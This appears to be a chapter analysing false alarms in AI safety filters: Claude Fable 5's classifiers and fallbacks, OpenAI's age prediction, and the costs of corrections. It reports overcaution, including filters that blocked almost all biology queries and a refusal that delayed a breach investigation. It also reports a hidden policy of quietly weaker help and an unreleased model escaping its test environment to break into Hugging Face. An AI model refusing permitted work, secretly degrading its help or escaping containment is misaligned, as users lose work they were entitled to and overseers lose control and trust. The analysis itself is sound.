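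The generous threshold makes sense only because a second stage checks the requests that the first stage flags. If the second stage failed and the system refused every flagged request, it would refuse a tenth of harmless requests.

Filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it also raise false alarms because they produce a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), which gives them many chances to misjudge a long harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by training the probe on scores averaged over several consecutive tokens, so that one abnormally high score can't get the whole answer flagged.

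### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched a much broader set of filters with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filters were stricter than ideal.

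Anthropic's filter could still redirect almost 50,000 sessions in every million. These include dangerous requests and many that Anthropic meant to redirect because they could serve good or bad purposes, so the redirection rate isn't a false-alarm rate. But at such rates, the total harm from needless redirections depends heavily on how good the fallback is. A filter that needlessly redirects 5% of sessions does less total harm than one that needlessly refuses requests in 0.05% of them only if a redirection is less than a hundredth as bad as a refusal.

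Anthropic accepted the false alarms to release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filters blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Biologists therefore got little from the launch, but a delay would have left both them and users in other fields without the model.

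Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the deliberate blocking of probably harmless requests a "safety margin" and describes this one as much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin covers the classifier's errors and also protects against adversaries, because someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only the low-risk requests in the margin.

### Complaints from researchers and users

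One filter drew complaints because users couldn't see it. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's plan for requests about developing competing AI models. Fable 5 would give less effective help with these requests without telling the user, instead of switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations send 0.1% of all traffic, the filter would affect about 30% of their requests.

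A researcher who gets a poor answer under such a policy can't tell whether the model failed or a filter interfered, so they have no reason to appeal. A day after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had walked back the policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. Anthropic now plans to visibly switch a narrow set of such requests to an Opus model.

The visible filters also caused problems for researchers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score didn't measure Fable 5's performance.

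Correcting a false alarm also takes some effort. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a flagged conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The original request may then trigger the filter again unless the user edits it. The filter also reads files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger it. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, a flagged request is refused unless they have configured a fallback. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but only in the categories where it finds the fewest false alarms.

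### How the filters changed

The filters became stricter before they became more precise. In June, after a report of a gap in the cybersecurity filter, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with an additional filter that, Anthropic said, flagged more harmless coding requests. it-daily's *False Positives* quotes a Reddit user who complained that far too many tasks now went to Opus 4.8. Such complaints show what annoys users, but they don't measure how often it happens.

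In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter by rewriting its rules to exempt harmless uses in more detail and retraining the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the old filter was triggered by almost all biology requests, the new one is still triggered by roughly 15%. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now mostly get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, but it gives no miss rate for either version, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a looser boundary.

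Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, a programming tool, will see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The 60% therefore overstates how much more accurate the classifier became, because some of the requests now allowed are ones the old filter stopped on purpose. Anthropic adds in the system card, a report on the model's safety tests, that it chose a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity. The filters still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

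Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 also shows how much the filters reduce performance. Mythos is the same model with looser filters, which Anthropic gives to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, even though an Opus model took over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's filters blocked. The filters therefore lowered the score by about 5 points, though chance may account for some of the gap.

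In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic keeps strong filters on Fable and points biomedical and security organisations to recently expanded verification programs. Vetting helps because it adds information that the text of a request doesn't contain. A question about a virus carries less risk when it comes from a known vaccine laboratory, so the developer can allow an answer without changing the threshold for everyone else.

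### A filter that slowed a security investigation

A false alarm can reduce safety if it stops someone who is trying to limit harm. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The safety penalty*, an August article by the security research group Cisco Talos, Hugging Face's main cloud-based model refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself, and this delayed its response.

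Cisco Talos doesn't name the model that refused. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент*, identifies Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and says their safeguards treated analysing an attack almost like carrying one out. If that is right, switching from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem, because a fallback is useful only if it can do the task that the filter blocked.

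A filter's threshold should be higher when a false alarm would do more harm, as with a robot that stops halfway across a road. If a refusal leaves an intruder in a company's systems for two more hours, and so does 100 times the harm of a usual refusal, the threshold should rise about a hundredfold. But an attacker can claim to be investigating an incident, so a filter can't safely apply the higher threshold to everyone who makes that claim. Vetting security teams before an emergency avoids this problem.

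Cisco Talos also argues that the filters slow defenders while attackers switch to models with fewer restrictions. When a filter misses a harmful request, the only harm that counts is what the answer adds to what other tools already make possible. Anthropic accepts that principle, and its proposed scale for rating gaps in filters gives a low capability score if weaker models could do the same thing. They disagree about the facts. Cisco Talos thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic considers Fable's underlying abilities in cybersecurity and biology uniquely dangerous. Both could be partly right, which would justify strict filters on requests to design viruses and looser ones on routine analysis of malicious software.

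The article doesn't give the length of the delay or show that it caused further damage, and a single incident can't show how often filters obstruct defenders. Its advice doesn't depend on this missing evidence. It recommends that security teams record how often models refuse their legitimate requests, and adds that they can set up a second model to take over automatically when the first one refuses.

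### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI applies a similar filter to whole ChatGPT accounts, using a classifier that estimates whether the user is under 18. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom, and that accounts of uncertain age would get the under-18 experience. The rollout began in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age.

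The under-18 version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, risky viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults can restore full access through Persona, an identity-verification company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops running the classifier on an account once an adult has verified their age.

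None of these announcements gives an error rate, so the following figures are invented. Out of a million accounts, 100,000 belong to minors.

| Threshold | Minors protected | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80,000 (80%) | 18,000 (2%) |
| Cautious | 90,000 (90%) | 45,000 (5%) |

The cautious threshold protects 10,000 more minors and restricts 27,000 more adults, or 2.7 adults for each minor. If two-thirds of those adults verify their age, 18,000 submit a selfie or an ID and 9,000 remain restricted.

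That burden seems reasonable if the restrictions prevent serious harm to even a small share of the minors, since most adults lose little and can recover it quickly. But OpenAI doesn't report how much harm the restrictions prevent, and the burden is heavier for some adults than others. Some have no suitable ID, and others use ChatGPT for private matters and don't want to link their face to the account. Verification is also unavailable for some accounts. In November, OpenAI warned on its help page that its mobile apps were showing the option to people who couldn't use it.

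Even adults whom the classifier labels correctly lose privacy, because it may draw on the general topics they discuss and the times when they are active. A higher threshold would reduce the number of selfies but not this analysis.

Appeals also reveal only one kind of error. An adult placed in the under-18 version has a reason to object, but a 15-year-old with full access usually doesn't. If OpenAI retrained its classifier only on the results of age checks, the training data would include many wrongly restricted adults and few missed minors, and the classifier would become less cautious. Anthropic's feedback button has the same problem, since nobody uses it to report that a dangerous request got through. OpenAI could measure how often its classifier misses minors by checking accounts that parents have linked to their own, although those families may not be typical.

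### Comparing fallbacks and corrections

The cases differ most in what follows a false alarm and in how easily someone can put it right.

| Filter | Result of a false alarm | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage check | A second classifier examines the request | Automatic |
| Second-stage check | The user gets no answer | Rewording the request |
| Visible Fable 5 filters | An older model answers | Editing the request, switching back or applying for vetted access |
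| Hidden limits on AI development | The user gets weaker help without notice | None, because the user doesn't know |
| Refusal during a security incident | The investigation is delayed | Another model, if one is ready |
| Age prediction | The account gets teen restrictions | A selfie or ID, where available |

A designer can include both features in the cost of a false alarm. If a share r of people correct the error at a cost of k each, and the rest bear the full loss L, the average cost is

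C_false = rk + (1 − r)L

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit if the person corrects it and 20 if they don't, while a miss causes a loss of 1,000. If two-thirds of people correct false alarms, the expected loss from each one, C_false, is about 7.3 and the threshold is 0.73%. If easier verification raises that share to 95%, C_false falls to 1.95 and the threshold to about 0.19%. Making corrections easier therefore justifies a more cautious filter. If the verification system stops working, C_false rises to 20, and the company should raise the threshold to about 2% until it has repaired the system.

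Correcting a false alarm also has to be harder for the people the filter is meant to stop than for legitimate users. A button that let anyone dismiss a flag would nearly eliminate the burden of false alarms, but it would let dangerous requests through just as easily. Age checks and vetting programs take more effort, but they provide evidence that the classifier didn't have.
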